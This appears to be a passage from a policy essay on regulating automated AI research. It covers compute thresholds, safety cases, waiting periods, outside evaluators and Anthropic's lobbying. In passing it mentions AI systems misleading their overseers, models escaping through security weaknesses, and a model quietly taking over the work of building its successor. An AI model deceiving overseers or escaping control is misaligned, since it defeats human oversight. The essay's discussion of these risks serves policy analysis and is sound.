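The largest new models would still exceed the thresholds. A company that becomes three times as efficient usually trains a better model rather than the same model with a third of the compute. If it kept using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would stay above both thresholds and get a model that would have needed 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. Compute thresholds are therefore a reasonable way to find the leading companies, but they track a particular danger poorly because smaller companies can reach the same capability a year or two later without crossing them.

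The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it knows the model exists. A legislature could also let officials lower the threshold. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts at 10^25 operations and lets the head of a new federal department adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. At the threefold rate, covering the same capability would mean lowering the threshold to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. That is roughly the amount of computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and far more organisations could afford it now.

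A law on automated research would need a trigger other than training compute, which does not include the experiments that a finished model runs. The trigger could be, for example, how much of a company's computing power its models direct.

### What would new rules require?

The most detailed proposal from a company comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests covering loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 30 November he published a fuller outline based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Other proposals overlap with his, though several go further.

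| Proposal | What would trigger it | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use and automation | Starting to train or internally use a new frontier model | Auditors with access to company records |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Being a frontier developer | A regulator that sees the evaluators' full findings |
| A safety case before training | Planning a model above a set level of compute or capability | A government agency or licensed testers |
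| A waiting period | Finishing a much more capable model | Evaluators who can see which models staff use |

Amodei would require companies to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training it or using it internally, not only before release. Companies would also have to report serious incidents, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This would close the gap left by laws that apply only once a company releases a product.

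A report on automation would also need a common measure. If one company counted lines of code and another counted research projects, a regulator could not compare them, and each would choose the measure that made it look better. thezvi expects companies could game any required risk report if they wanted to, and therefore supports independent audits. An auditor could check a sample of projects and record who chose the experiment, who ran it and who decided what to do with the result. That would take more work than counting code, but it would show whether people still make the decisions.

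In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that started this debate, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Because the evaluators would be there continuously, they could notice a model gradually taking over the work of building its successor, which an annual inspection might miss.

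According to thezvi, the evaluators have so far received less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic's research pace show how much the terms of access matter. A law could let companies redact the public version of such a report while sending the full version to a regulator.

**Safety cases.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some of the proposals would effectively require one before a training run. Under Amodei's outline, regulators could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, as well as a release. They could also stop a company from training a model above certain capability thresholds until its safety measures caught up. Diario TI notes that he suggests no values for those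 thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency.

The Sanders–Casar bill is much stricter. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need government authorisation to develop covered models, and that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune one until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules. Some reckless violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill remains in committee.

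Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would temporarily ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The reach of such a ban would depend on how it defined "self-improving". Every leading company would already be breaking the law if the term included any model that helps to write training code. But if it covered only models that build their successors with no human involvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step without reading it.

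The National Law Review describes a milder version of a safety case. A company would need documented human approval before a model could modify itself or build its successor, and a named senior person would have the authority to stop it. Financial regulators similarly make brokers name a supervisor for automated trading. Documented approval would at least show who made the decision, but it would mean little if that person could not follow what the model was doing.

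**Some people in the AI industry want to be able to slow AI development.** Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, complained that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", Mint reported. More than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI research, according to Fist and Khan.

Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

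A waiting period would probably have only a small effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers kept working with their previous best AI system, which was only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the model is right, his own proposal would provide about a third of a year at the shorter end of the range, though such models depend heavily on their assumptions.

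Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude followed once self-improvement took off, the waits would total only 84 days.

A waiting period is easy to check, at least in principle. An evaluator can look at the logs to see whether staff used the new model for research during the wait, without having to judge whether the model is safe. But someone has to decide when a model is "much more capable" than the last, and a series of small improvements might never trigger the wait unless the rule counted them together.

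An agreement between companies or countries would be harder to verify. Scientific American reported that in June Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism", modelled loosely on missile treaties, and acknowledged that companies would need a credible way to prove they had slowed down. Inspectors could count AI chips as they count missiles, but the same chips can both serve customers and train a successor model, so a count would not show whether a company had slowed down.

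### Does Anthropic want what it proposes?

Anthropic's lobbying has not matched Amodei's essay. In October it promoted a draft federal bill that would let the government block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. An outside evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge to block the release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

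Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called Amodei's essay "very good", but said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, which did none of what the essay describes. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him proposing to test Anthropic by writing the strong bill that Amodei outlined and seeing whether the company supports it.

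His criticism of Anthropic's motives is fair, but it doesn't address whether the rules would work. The five principles would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so a company could support them because it sincerely wanted to slow down or because it wanted to slow its rivals. Amodei now says any federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, which contradicts the October draft's plan to override some state laws.

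### Could lawmakers design such rules?

Ball takes self-improvement seriously but opposes safety standards for it, at least for now. He doubts that officials could write standards that improve on what companies already do, and thinks trying would probably make safety worse. He also expects more advanced AI to change what standards can achieve and which ones would be desirable. A rule written today might require tests that are useless within a year.

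He wants independent audits instead. In Hyperdimensional, he argues that investors trust Walmart's accounts because an independent auditor checks them, while nobody verifies the safety policies that AI companies publish. He puts the average cost of a financial audit at less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue. Illinois has since passed a law requiring such audits, but they test only compliance, so they don't restrict automation at a company that never promised to limit it.

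Supporters of regulation have a partial answer to Ball. The National Law Review suggests that regulators name the conduct they want to prevent, such as a system misleading its overseers, and let each company work out how to prevent it. Officials would then not have to choose the right test or training method. Amodei adds that self-regulation is not enough because one careless company could endanger the public.

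Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project accept much of Ball's premise but draw the opposite conclusion. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody knows how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, so approving models case by case would only give dangerous companies "a stamp of approval". Ball sees this ignorance as a reason to wait before regulating, while Westover and Sheffield see it as a reason not to trust regulators to approve individual models. Waiting is sensible if AI progress is slow enough for knowledge to catch up in the meantime, but METR's findings make that less likely than it looked in February.

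Ball's objection is strongest against licensing, because an agency cannot approve a training run without some idea of what is safe. It is much weaker against reporting requirements, because a government can ask how much AI development is automated without knowing how much would be too much.

Robin Hanson, an economist, objects to the scope of such rules. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year, with a range of 3 to 30. At the tenfold rate, answers that cost $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. The estimate covers using AI, not training it, but the consequence is similar, since a rule that covers a handful of companies now would soon have to cover thousands to control the same capability. Hanson also sees no clear line between AI and other software, so he expects regulators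 to extend their reach to most software and, in effect, to need a world government.

Proponents reply that they would regulate only the most advanced companies, and Amodei's outline explicitly exempts smaller ones. Hanson anticipated this reply, and makes a good point: if the rules really held the leaders back, others would catch up and regulators would have to cover them too. A 60-day wait might not have to be extended to many other companies because it would barely slow the leaders, but for the same reason it would not improve safety much. A pause long enough to matter would probably have to be extended as Hanson predicts, unless the companies used it to solve the safety problem.

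Hanson doubts that delaying powerful AI would teach researchers much about controlling it, because people mostly learn to control things by observing them. Amodei agrees that this was true in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. But he argues in his September essay that researchers can already use current models to study how AI goes wrong. Those models would still be available to study during a slowdown.

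Anthropic's own delay gives a little evidence of what companies might do with the time. The company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring. According to The Straits Times, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Those repairs could make it harder for a model to escape, but they don't show whether Claude would build a trustworthy successor.
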